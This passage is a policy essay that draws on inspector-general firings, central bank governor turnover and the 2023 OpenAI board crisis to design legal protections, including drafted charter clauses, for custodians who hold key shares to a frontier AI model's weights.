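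Publicity helped Linick's investigations survive his removal. Within days, Congress and the press knew what he had been investigating, and anyone who buried those inquiries would have attracted attention. The inspector general's office published its report on the arms sales in August 2020 and its report on the errands in April 2021, which found that Pompeo had broken ethics rules. A weight custodian's work could not survive in this way, because the custodian's refusal to release the key ends when they leave, and the successor can release it on the first day.

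A bipartisan group of senators also told Trump that citing lost confidence, without further explanation, did not satisfy the law. The House passed the HEROES Act, which would have allowed a president to remove an inspector general only on grounds such as inefficiency, malfeasance or abuse of authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. The Senate did not pass it.

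### The repairs of 2022

Congress kept at-will removal but tightened the procedure in December 2022. The president had to send Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for the removal. If anyone had investigated the inspector general in connection with the removal, the letter had to name the investigators and give the findings of any completed inquiry.

| Gap in 2020 | Rule from December 2022 | What a president could still do |
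|---|---|---|
| A bare statement of lost confidence | Detailed, case-specific reasons | Give poor reasons, since no outsider has to approve them |
| Leave during the notice period | No leave in the 30 days before removal, unless the president finds that the inspector poses a threat | Find a threat |
| Leave at other times | Only the president may impose it, normally after 15 days' notice to Congress | Give the notice, or find a threat |
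| Department officials as acting inspectors | The inspector's deputy takes over by default, and any substitute must come from an inspector general's office | Choose a friendlier person from another inspector general's office |
| No notice when replacing an acting inspector | 30 days' notice, with reasons | Give the notice |

The rules on who may serve as acting inspector general are the most carefully drafted. If the inspector general has named a first assistant in writing, that person takes over, and otherwise the principal deputy does. Anyone else chosen must normally have worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 days of the previous year, not counting time as an acting inspector general. These conditions would have excluded Akard and Elliott, but not O'Donnell, because he was already an inspector general. Congress also limited each person to one acting post at a time, but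 O'Donnell had only one, since his other job was permanent.

The list of threats that justify immediate leave is looser. It covers danger to people, evidence and government property, and anything else that would jeopardise legitimate government interests. The president decides whether one of these applies. The succession rule is also ambiguous. It takes effect when an inspector "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and lawyers have long argued over whether the same phrase in the Vacancies Act covers someone the president has fired.

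Biden used the new procedure twice in 2024. His notice to Congress about Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, gave more detail about a misconduct investigation than earlier notices had, but Senator Chuck Grassley still thought it inadequate. Biden also notified Congress before replacing the acting inspector general at the Commerce Department with a senior official from the Interior Department's inspector general's office, the kind of substitute the 2022 rules allow. These cases are some evidence that the rules can influence a president who accepts that they bind him.

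### The email of 24 January 2025

On the evening of 24 January 2025, Trump's fifth day back in office, the White House personnel office dismissed inspectors general across the government immediately in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* counts 17 people. In a letter that refers to 18 offices, Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded the missing notice and reasons. Trump had not replied eight months later.

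Mike Ware, the Small Business Administration's inspector general and leader of the inspectors' council, replied the same night, saying the email was not legally sufficient to dismiss the inspectors general. But their departments cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, so they could not continue their work.

Eight of the inspectors, including Ware and Christi Grimm, sued on 12 February. They wanted a declaration that the firings had no legal effect, an order letting them work, and back pay. According to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025), the government argued that the law did not require a president to wait 30 days after telling Congress. This is a strained reading of a rule that the notice must come "not later than 30 days before the removal", and Trump had not sent a notice anyway. The government also argued that the law intruded on the president's constitutional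 powers. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), Soskin, himself a former inspector general, supported the government on the ground that removal at will is the overwhelming default for executive officials.

Judge Ana Reyes doubted early on that she could help the inspectors much. In March she asked them what harm they were suffering, given that if she reinstated them, they might serve only 30 more days, and on leave. The 2022 law was supposed to prevent such leave, but it had an exception for threats, so she could not rule leave out.

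### What the court would and would not do

On 24 September 2025 Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, writing, "That much is obvious." Government Executive (2025) quotes her description of the missing notice as "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". But she refused to reinstate anyone. To win an injunction, the inspectors had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* quotes her conclusion that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". She added that if she reinstated them, Trump could give proper notice and lawfully remove them a month later.

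Congress's notice rule gives an inspector general only 30 more days in office, so a court enforcing it can restore only those 30 days. Cook could obtain an injunction because her protection had no expiry date, so a wrongful removal might deprive her of years in office.

Reyes measured the harm by what the inspectors had lost, but Congress had required notice mainly to protect investigations and to let its members ask questions while the inspector was still at work. By the day of the ruling, the eight offices had been without their inspectors for 243 days. Trump had nominated successors at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one, at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A president who ignored the notice requirement could avoid a month's delay and a detailed explanation, and would face a critical court opinion and perhaps a bill for back pay.

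Greenblatt (2025), a former inspector general at the Interior Department, is more hopeful. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, he argues that a court's recognition that the dismissals were unlawful matters in itself. That recognition may matter to voters and to a later president who wants to restore the custom, but it is less useful to someone who needs protection within a month.

Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, and told both sides to report back within 14 days of the decision, which they did on 13 July 2026. On 20 July she told them to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, with written requests due on 3 August and a conference in the week of 24 August. As of 22 July, nearly 18 months after the email, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* showed no ruling on back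 pay. *Slaughter* does not necessarily decide the outcome, because a notice rule affects when a president can remove someone, not whether he can. But the government had argued that even a notice rule is unconstitutional, and Reyes had described the precedents limiting removal as on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice".

A ruling of 26 October 2026 shows what a stronger statute can add. The Justice Department had fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, by email in July 2025. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, the judge explained that civil service law allows the removal of prosecutors like her only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026). CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that he reinstated her retroactively and awarded back pay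 up to the day in December when she accepted another job. Her protection had no 30-day limit, so the government could not argue that she would soon have lost her job anyway. Still, the ruling came 15 months after the firing, and she received only money and a corrected record.

### Requiring a large majority

Some inspectors general have protection that does not depend on the remover behaving well. The US Postal Service is overseen by nine governors, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. They choose its inspector general for a seven-year term and can remove them only for cause and with the written agreement of at least seven governors, so any three can block a removal. Many smaller agencies run by a board have a looser rule, which requires the written agreement of two-thirds of the members.

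The number of votes required matters a good deal. If each of nine governors independently had a 50% chance of supporting a removal, a simple majority would remove the inspector half the time, but seven or more would agree only about 9% of the time. The gap would be smaller in practice, because governors talk to each other and may owe their seats to the same president. But whoever wants the removal would still have to persuade more people, and any of them could object before it happens, whereas under a notice rule the objections come after the decision.

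As with the custodians' threshold, a fixed number is safer than a fraction of the sitting members, because if only one member is left, that member alone can meet a two-thirds requirement. Requiring seven governors avoids this but makes removal impossible when fewer than seven are serving. From December 2016 to August 2018, the Postal Service had no governors, so nobody could have dismissed a corrupt inspector general. Nobody could appoint a permanent one either, so an acting official ran the office.

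Either version is only as strong as the voters' own job security. The governors also have for-cause protection, but it may no longer hold after *Slaughter*. If a president could dismiss governors at will, he or she could keep replacing them, with the Senate's consent, until seven agreed.

The same would happen in a company that let seven of its nine directors remove a custodian. A leader with six allies on the board would be one vote short, but a leader who was also a founder with enough voting shares could elect a seventh. A supermajority requirement protects custodians only if the leader cannot replace the people who vote. The charter could require all three judges on the custodians' removal panel to agree. One honest judge could then block an unjust removal, although one stubborn or bribed judge could also keep a corrupt custodian in place.

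### Thirty days for a weight custodian

Suppose notice were the custodians' only protection, so that the leader could dismiss any of the five after 30 days and choose the successor. If two custodians agree to a release and three refuse, the leader needs to replace only one and can have the weights on day 31. If all five refuse, the leader needs three replacements but can still have the weights on day 31 by giving all three notices on the same day. Staggered terms would have delayed the leader by two to three years, but notice periods can run at the same time, so a unanimous refusal gains the custodians no extra time.

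Leave would be less of a problem for a custodian than it was for Linick, who had to be at work to run his investigations. A custodian can keep refusing after the leader sends them home. The danger is again an acting replacement with a working share. A rule about dismissals would not cover an acting official, which is why Fine and Behm had no notice period.

The notice should therefore depend on a change in who holds a share, whatever caused the change. It would then cover resignations, expired terms and temporary appointments as well as dismissals. It also has to be a condition of the change. The inspectors' departments could shut them out first and argue about the statute later, but a company cannot present the custodians with an accomplished fact if the people who issue key shares refuse to act without proof of notice. A seventh paragraph could follow the six in the custodians' removal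 clause:

7. At least 30 days before anyone new receives a key share, the company must tell the other custodians, the removal panel, every outside appointer and the government regulator named in the charter who will receive it, whom that person replaces and why the seat is open. Nobody may issue the share without written confirmation from all of them that they have received this notice. Any of them may ask a court to enforce this paragraph.

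How well notice works depends on who reads it. Congress was a reasonable choice for inspectors general because it is separate from the president and controls money he needs, but it did not stop any of these removals. The equivalents in a company are the board and the shareholders, but a leader may control both, and shareholders may want the release for its profits. A regulator has legal powers but may be slow or under pressure from a government that wants the model.

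The other custodians are the most useful recipients of the notice, because they understand what a change of holder means and can withhold their own shares while they ask questions. The outside appointers can check whether the vacancy is genuine, and the panel can say whether it has authorised a removal. The last sentence of the paragraph gives each of them a contractual right to sue, so that none has to show a personal injury before going to court. If the law had clearly given Congress or one of its committees a right to sue in 2025, Reyes might have had to consider harm other than the loss of a month's work.

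If every recipient must send confirmation, a hostile regulator could keep a seat empty by leaving the letter unanswered. To prevent this, the company could accept proof of delivery after a week. The wait would also lengthen ordinary vacancies, but the company can avoid most of that delay by giving notice of the reserve custodians when the appointers first name them. A reserve named a year earlier could then take over within days of a custodian's death.

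Deciding how much to tell the public is harder. Press attention helped Linick's investigations continue, and a leader may fear news coverage more than a letter to a regulator. But if the company publishes a new custodian's name, kidnappers and bribers will know whom to approach. The company could announce that a custodian is being replaced and why, and give the new custodian's name only to the people on the list.

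## Pressure, forced resignation and changes to the rules

Hearings, court review and notice apply when a lab leader openly replaces a custodian. A leader can avoid them by making the post so difficult or unpleasant that the custodian resigns, or by rewriting the rules that protect the post. Central bank governors offer the best evidence on how often this works, because there have been hundreds of them and the laws protecting them range from strict to very weak.

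### How often protected governors leave anyway

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared law with practice in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each central bank's charter from 0 to 1 on 16 points, including who could dismiss the governor and how much the bank could lend to the government. Then they counted how often the governor changed. The rank correlation between the two was practically zero. Some of their figures for the 1980s, with the average stay they imply, give an idea of the mismatch:

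| Country | Legal independence | Changes of governor per year | Implied average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 10 years |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 10 years |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| Chile | 0.46 | 0.80 | 15 months |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 year |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.10 | 10 years |
| Norway | 0.17 | 0.10 | 10 years |

Longer legal terms for central bank governors were associated with lower turnover, but the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about a year.

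The zero correlation is weaker evidence against removal protection than it looks. Only a fifth of the legal score concerns the governor's appointment, term, dismissal and other government posts, while half concerns limits on lending, so a bank could score well even if the president could dismiss its governor at any time. Low turnover is also ambiguous because, as Cukierman and colleagues point out, a subservient governor may stay for a long time.

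Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, tried to separate suspicious changes of governor from ordinary ones. In data from 1972 to 2006, they looked for governors who left early and for successors who came from the government's executive branch. Only these two kinds of change raised inflation. This is a reason to look at the successor as well as the departing governor, although their test would miss a docile governor recruited from a friendly private bank.

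A newer study, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026), comes closer to counting political replacements. It covers 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. Where a governor left early, or the press mentioned friction or favouritism, all three researchers read the coverage and judged the motive. They classed 50 of the 132 changes, or 38%, as political. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies, and 11 of the 28 central banks had no political changes. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, against 6.1 years for the others. Fifteen of the 50 governors who came in through a political change belonged to a political party when they started, compared with four of the other 82. Again, the strength of the law had almost no relation to how often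 political changes happened.

The 38% includes cases in which a governor finished a term normally and the government then chose an ally. Bolhuis and colleagues count a resignation over a personal scandal as non-political. Their examples include Hafize Gaye Erkan, who left Turkey's central bank in 2024 after a newspaper reported that her father had interfered in the bank's work, which the bank denied. This rule makes sense for a real scandal, but it could miss a governor whom the government forced out with a convenient accusation.

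Governments pressure central bank governors more often than they replace them. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used country reports to track 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about 10% were reported to be under pressure, nearly always to loosen monetary policy, and banks with strong legal independence were often among them. An earlier summary by Binder, with data to the start of 2019, reported that 39% had faced pressure at least once since 2010. Legal independence was uncorrelated with pressure overall, though in poorer countries stronger legal independence went with slightly less pressure. These counts are probably too low, because analysts writing country reports are unlikely to hear about a phone call if the governor quietly complies.

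### What strong laws do to appointments

Stronger protection can lead governments to put more weight on loyalty when they choose central bank governors. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, studied 317 appointments in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They judged each new governor's independence from biographies, press coverage and a survey that 262 economists answered. Appointments did not become more independent as the laws improved. Where central banks had gained the power to set monetary policy, reforms meant to insulate the governor were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of control make more use of another. The tendency was weaker in countries under outside constraints, such as those preparing to join the European Union.

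This is a reason not to strengthen custodians' removal protections alone. A leader who cannot dismiss custodians has more reason to care who is appointed, so stronger tenure protection makes outside appointment more important.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in all these studies. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), which uses data on 137 countries, finds that high inflation makes a governor more likely to lose the post. Frequent turnover may therefore mean that a government is punishing failure rather than disobedience. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010) found that elections and political instability also make early departures more likely. Countries whose politicians habitually interfere may pass the strictest laws, which would hide any good the laws do. Nobody can observe how many governors would have lost their jobs without these laws.

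Bolhuis and colleagues' shares of political changes measure something different, but using them as success rates can still give a rough sense of scale. Suppose a leader tries to force out every custodian who refuses, and each attempt has an independent 13% chance of success. If three of the five custodians refuse, the leader needs only one of them to go, and the chance that at least one does is 34%. If all five refuse, the leader needs three to go, and the chance is about 2%. With a 48% success rate, these chances rise to 86% and 46%. The leader would still need friendly successors, but the example suggests that a bare majority of refusers is fragile even where each of them is fairly safe.

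### Changing the rules: Turkey

Turkish law used to give the central bank governor a five-year term and let the government remove him only on narrow grounds. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, decrees abolished the guaranteed term and gave the president the power to appoint and dismiss the governor. The change applied to the governor already in office, Murat Çetinkaya.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed Çetinkaya in July 2019 and said openly that the governor had not followed instructions on rates. According to Ioannidou and colleagues, the next governor, Murat Uysal, served from 6 July 2019 to 7 November 2020, and his successor, Naci Ağbal, from 8 November 2020 to 20 March 2021. Ağbal was an ally who had been Erdoğan's finance minister, but he raised rates sharply, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days after the last increase.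 A fixed term can leave a president with an appointee who no longer agrees with him, but the new rules let Erdoğan remove one in a day.

In 2024 Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the power to dismiss a governor early, but by then all three governors had been gone for years.

Turkey had also changed central bank governors often in the past, every two and a half years on average between 1950 and 1989, though the governors who served from 2001 to 2016 stayed for about five years each. After the decree, the president could remove a governor without a pretext or a negotiated resignation.

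A lab leader who controlled the custodians' rules could do something similar. The obvious defence is to let nobody change the rules without the custodians' consent. Three consents would be too few. A leader who has won over three custodians can already obtain one release, and those three could then lower the threshold for every later release. An eighth paragraph of the custodians' rules could require four:

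8. A change to these rules needs the written consent of at least four custodians and a majority of the outside appointers. The number four does not fall when seats are empty. No change may shorten a sitting custodian's term, reduce that custodian's pay or add a ground for removing that custodian. This paragraph also governs changes to itself.

The appointers' consent is required because custodians could otherwise vote themselves longer terms or higher pay. The ban on changes that affect sitting custodians would have protected Çetinkaya, at least on paper. It also gives the leader less to gain from a rule change, since a shorter term would apply only to future appointees.

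The drawback is that two custodians could block the repair of a real defect, such as an outdated encryption method, and if two seats were empty, nobody could change the rules until a successor arrived. The rules could put purely technical standards in a separate schedule that three custodians can update, provided the schedule cannot change the threshold, the number of seats or who receives a share.

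A clause that protects a custodian from removal also depends on the rules that rank above it. The protections in Turkey's central bank law failed when the country's constitutional system changed, and a company's owners may similarly be able to undo a custodian's protections by amending the company's charter.

### Investigations and public threats: Jerome Powell

Donald Trump, who had chosen Jerome Powell to chair the Federal Reserve, began threatening to fire him in 2018, when the bank raised interest rates. In his second term Trump demanded lower rates, called on Powell to resign and attacked the roughly $2.5 billion cost of renovating the bank's headquarters. In January 2026 Powell announced that the Justice Department had served the Federal Reserve with grand jury subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his Senate testimony about the renovation. He called the testimony a pretext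 and said the department had made the threat because the bank set interest rates on its own judgment.

The threats did not make Powell resign. His four-year term as chair ended in May 2026, and Central Banking, a trade publication, describes Kevin Warsh's first steps in the job. It is harder to know whether the threats affected decisions. The Federal Reserve cut rates three times in late 2025 and attributed the cuts to a weakening job market. That may be the full explanation, but it is not possible to tell from a vote whether a member gave in to pressure or honestly changed their mind.

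Powell was also unusually hard to intimidate because he was a wealthy former partner at the investment firm Carlyle, was near the end of a long public career, and had the support of a large institution's lawyers. Yakiv Smolii, the governor of Ukraine's central bank, resigned in July 2020 and blamed systematic political pressure. According to GlobalCapital's *EM leaders bullying central bank governors are harming their countries*, President Volodymyr Zelensky appointed a replacement within weeks, and the deputy governor resigned a week after an investor call with the new governor. In Greece, prosecutors charged the wife of the central bank governor, Yannis Stournaras. Ioannidou and colleagues report that many people saw the charges as a way to pressure him to resign, and that a court cleared her after many years.

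A company can sue a custodian for breach of confidence, report the custodian to the police or hire private investigators. Defending even a hopeless lawsuit can cost more than a custodian earns in a year. The rules should therefore guarantee in advance that legal costs will be paid as the bills arrive. Reimbursement after a win would be of little use to a custodian who ran out of money and had to settle in the second month. Covering close relatives too would be sensible, given the Greek case.

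One drawback is that the scheme would sometimes pay for the defence of a custodian who had in fact sold a vote. The custodian could be made to repay the money after a final finding of corruption, though in practice much of it would never be recovered. That loss seems tolerable, because the alternative is to let the accuser control whether a custodian can afford a defence.

Money is also a limited defence, because it does not give back the time a case takes or repair a reputation, and it does little against a threat of prison. Hiding how each custodian voted could help against such threats. The Federal Reserve publishes its rate-setters' votes by name, so a president knows whom to attack. Custodians could announce only whether a request had succeeded and keep individual votes sealed for a year or two, except from the removal panel. That would delay public accountability, and a determined leader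 might still guess who had refused, particularly if all five had.

### Loss of pay during a dispute: Alvaro Bedoya

When Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, both sued to get their posts back. Their pay stopped, but the law bars commissioners from any other business or employment, and that ban might still have applied to them because they claimed to still be commissioners. Bedoya resigned in June, saying that he needed an income to support his family.

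Bedoya's resignation ended his case. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the district court dismissed his claims as moot, meaning it no longer had a live dispute to decide, while Slaughter's claims went ahead. The government had removed one of its two opponents from the lawsuit without winning an argument against him. This made no difference in the end, because the Supreme Court later ruled against Slaughter, but Bedoya would still have lost his seat if she had won.

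Economists have long treated pay as part of independence. Cukierman and colleagues asked specialists, in a questionnaire on how central banks worked in practice, who set top officials' salaries. A bank scored highest if it set them itself or the law fixed them, and lowest if politicians set them. The question made up only a small part of their index, and they did not test its effect separately.

The custodians' removal clause says that a custodian keeps being paid until the panel has ruled. But a company that has broken the other rules may break that one as well, and the custodian would then have to sue for the salary needed to fund the lawsuit. It would be safer to put the money out of the company's reach before any dispute begins. With one term ending each year, the five custodians have between one and five years left just after an appointment, for a total of 15 years. At an illustrative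 salary of $200,000 a year, the company would have to set aside $3 million, a small sum for a frontier AI company.

9. Before a custodian takes office, the company pays the salary for the whole term into a fund. A trustee whom the outside appointers choose holds the fund and pays the custodian every month until the custodian leaves the seat. The fund also pays legal costs as they arise in any case connected with the office, including a case against a close relative. The custodian repays these costs only after a final finding that he or she took a benefit from an interested party or deliberately disclosed a share. While the fund is below its agreed minimum, the custodians may not consider a release request from the company.

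The last sentence gives the leader a reason to keep paying. A company that withholds money from the fund to wear down a custodian cannot ask for the weights until it has refilled the fund. In an emergency it could do this by bank transfer, so the rule should not delay an honest request by more than a day.

A part-time post would also reduce the danger, because custodians with another career would not depend on this salary. But they would depend on another employer, which may be one of the AI company's customers or hope to become one. The leader could privately ask a university president or a law firm's senior partner to pressure the custodian. This could be more effective than stopping the custodian's pay, and the custodians' contracts would not bind the university or the firm. The appointers can ask candidates about such ties and prefer people who are retired or whose employers have no business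 with the company.

The fund doesn't prevent the leader from paying a custodian to resign. If the custodian has three years' salary remaining, the leader can offer thirty. The removal clause forbids custodians to take money from anyone with an interest in a release, but the threat of removal wouldn't deter someone who has just been paid to leave. The contracts would need a right to recover such payments afterwards, though a custodian who hid the money might still keep it.

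### Mass pressure: OpenAI in November 2023

In the cases described so far, a powerful person pressured an office holder. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, most of the pressure came from employees and investors, and it reversed a decision the board had full legal power to make. This account relies mainly on Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025).

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his post as chair of the board and resigned the same day. That left the four directors who had made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. By Saturday the board reportedly wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and staff. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced that it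 would hire both men to lead a new research laboratory. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo remained on the new board, alongside Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The other three agreed to leave because the company they governed was about to lose nearly all its employees. No court had ruled against the directors, and nobody had dismissed them.

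In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. So the board's formal power had been of little use until its membership changed, and that power lasted only days once the directors used it.

Custodians would have one advantage over these directors, who had to carry through a disruptive decision against resistance. Custodians who refuse a release leave everything as it is, so customers can go on using the running model and most employees would have no reason to sign anything. That could change quickly if the refusal threatened the company's survival, for example after a data centre failure or when a competitor was about to overtake it. A leader could then tell employees that three strangers were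 destroying their savings, since employees often own shares in the company.

The choice of successors mattered as much as the resignations. According to Fan and Nguyen, the employees' letter asked for two new independent directors and named Taylor and Will Hurd. Taylor became chair of the new board. He may have been an excellent choice, but one side had proposed him during the dispute. If custodians resigned under similar pressure and the leader's supporters suggested their replacements, the leader could get the weights without breaking any dismissal rule.

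### Resigning without handing over the seat

One remedy is to let a resignation take effect only when an independent successor takes the seat. This would prevent a sudden gap and stop a group of custodians from leaving overnight as part of a deal. But it would also keep a frightened custodian in the position that makes them worth threatening. Unable to leave right away, they might approve the release to end the threats.

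If a release requires a fixed number of approvals, an empty seat has the same effect as a refusal. A custodian who leaves immediately therefore does not directly help the leader, and the danger comes from the successor. The power to approve a release should be separate from the seat's other duties, so that it ends immediately while the other duties can wait for a successor.

10. From the moment a custodian gives notice of resignation, that custodian's share does not count towards a release. The custodian otherwise keeps the seat until a successor chosen by the outside appointers takes it, or for 90 days, whichever is shorter. The successor comes from the list of reserves that existed before the notice. The custodian may withdraw the notice within 14 days. Nobody may make a resignation a condition of a payment, a settlement or an offer of work.

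Under this rule, a threatened custodian can resign the same afternoon without bringing whoever made the threat any closer to having three shares. The custodian can still vote against a change to the rules and help the others issue new shares. The right to withdraw a resignation is for people who resign in a panic or under a threat that later passes. Sutskever's change of mind over one weekend suggests how unsettled people can be during such a crisis.

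Because the names on the reserve list are settled months earlier, nobody can use the campaign to choose the replacements or propose a compromise candidate at the height of the dispute. The leader would have to influence the list beforehand, when there may be little reason to do so, or pressure the appointers instead. A university or foundation that appoints a custodian may give in to public anger faster than the custodian would. Having several appointers of different kinds reduces this risk but does not remove it.

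A contract also cannot make people work. A court would be very unlikely to order an unwilling custodian to attend meetings for 90 days, and one determined to leave can stop answering. The practical incentive to stay is the salary, which the trustee could withhold from a custodian who abandons the post during the handover. If three custodians resigned together and stopped cooperating, the remaining two could neither release the key nor issue new shares, because both require three existing shares. The weights would be lost for good unless at least one of the three came back or handed over a share. To prevent this, each custodian could leave a sealed backup of their share with a separate depositary, who would open it only for an independent successor and with the removal panel's written approval.

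The backup makes the depositaries a new target, because a leader who controlled three of them would no longer need the custodians. The outside appointers would therefore have to choose a different depositary for each share, and the depositaries could have no ties to the company or to one another.

None of these rules protects against the employees' most effective threat, which was to leave. If several hundred researchers took what they know to another company, they could probably build a comparable model there eventually, and the weights held by the custodians would no longer be needed.

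## Binding a private company to the protections

A company that adopted the ten rules for custodians could delete them a week after three custodians refused a request. Donald Trump could not change the Federal Reserve Act before he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, because only Congress can do that. Requiring four custodians to consent to any change in the company's rules helps only if the lab leader can't replace the document that contains the requirement, and if someone can sue to enforce it.

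### Where the rules could stand

The custodian's own contract is the weakest place to put the protections. The company can offer each successor a different contract, and if it breaks a promise of five years' work, it usually owes only money, because courts very rarely force an employer and an employee to keep working together. A custodian with three years left at the illustrative salary of $200,000 could claim at most $600,000 in pay, less whatever they earned elsewhere.

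A judge may be more willing to forbid one specific act than to force people to work together. The company should therefore promise in the contract not to issue a replacement key share, as well as promising the custodian a job. The outside appointers and the other custodians should also be parties to the contract, so that they can continue the case if the dismissed custodian runs out of money and settles.

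Bylaws, a company's internal rules, are not much safer. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, stockholders can always amend them. Most companies also let the board of directors amend them, so a leader with a loyal board could rewrite the custodians' terms at a single meeting.

The charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, is harder to change. The board must propose an amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. The charter can require a larger majority, and it can create a special class of stock whose holders must consent to any amendment that would harm their rights. If the outside appointers held that class, the leader could not delete the rules with ordinary votes. The charter is also the safest place for the custodians' power to refuse. Delaware law lets the board manage the company except where the statute or the charter provides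 otherwise, so someone could challenge a veto that appeared only in the bylaws.

A leader could still try to escape the charter by merging the company into a new one whose charter doesn't provide for custodians. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), a company planned a merger that would eliminate the special rights of its preferred stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the stockholders were entitled to vote on the merger because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, preferred stockholders had no vote under a charter without those words.

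With a trust, the company instead gives property to trustees, who must use it for the purpose stated in the trust deed. The property could be the special stock or the devices that hold the key shares. The company can't take it back unless the deed allows this, and a court can reinstate a wrongly removed trustee and order the property returned. But a trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries who can complain, so the deed must name someone to enforce it.

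The company writes all of these instruments except a licence or statute, which only a regulator or legislature can change. A licence or statute can also give a dismissed custodian a right to return to work.

| Where the rules stand | Who can change them | Who can sue | Likely result for a dismissed custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Company and custodian together; the company alone for successors | The parties and anyone the contract names | Money, perhaps also an order against issuing a new share |
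| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually the board | Mainly stockholders | An order that the removal was invalid, if the rule still exists |
| Charter | Board and stockholders, plus any special class whose rights would suffer | Mainly stockholders, including the special class | An order blocking or undoing the removal |
| Trust deed | Whoever the deed names, or nobody | Trustees and the enforcers the deed names | Return to the post and return of the property |
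| Licence or statute | Regulator or legislature | The regulator, and others if the law says so | Whatever the law provides, which can include reinstatement |

Making a company a public benefit corporation does not fill the gap in who can sue. Anthropic has this legal form, which requires directors to balance stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose. TIME reported in 2024 that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, knew of no way for the public to sue over that purpose. He called it "a flexibility, not a mandate". A custodian who owned no stock would be in much the same position as the public unless the charter or a contract gave custodians the right to sue.

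### Section 141(k) and why it leaves custodians out

Delaware already has a for-cause rule for some directors. Under section 141(k) of its corporation law, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. The main exception is for a staggered board ("classified" in the statute), whose directors sit in two or three groups, with one group's term ending each year. Stockholders can remove these directors only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise.

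The requirement of "cause" limits removal to some degree here. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the president of the company that owned the film studio MGM wanted stockholders to remove two hostile directors. The Delaware judge held that failing to cooperate with the president was not cause, but that a deliberate plan to harass him could be. The directors were also entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before the vote. A custodian would want the same distinction between refusing to cooperate and misconduct.

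Section 141(k) applies only to directors. A custodian might be an employee, contractor, trustee or officer of the company, and the section protects none of these. Giving custodians staggered terms like a board's therefore doesn't give them the directors' protection against removal.

Making the custodians directors would solve this problem but cause worse ones. They would help run the company and owe duties to it and its stockholders, who might want a release because it would be profitable. The ordinary rules for a staggered board allow at most three groups and three-year terms, so five seats with one term ending each year would need special provisions in the charter. Stockholders could also amend the charter to end the staggering and then remove directors without cause.

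Section 141(k) may work better for protecting the directors who protect the custodians. When a special class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board through such stock. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' special stock is gone.

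Delaware's section 225 could help a custodian more directly. It lets a director, a stockholder, or an officer whose post is in dispute ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to decide who holds the post. These cases move quickly, and the judge can order the company to leave things as they are until the ruling. Custodians might be able to use this procedure if the company's charter made them officers and let outsiders appoint and remove them, but nobody has tested it for such a post.

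### Ben & Jerry's

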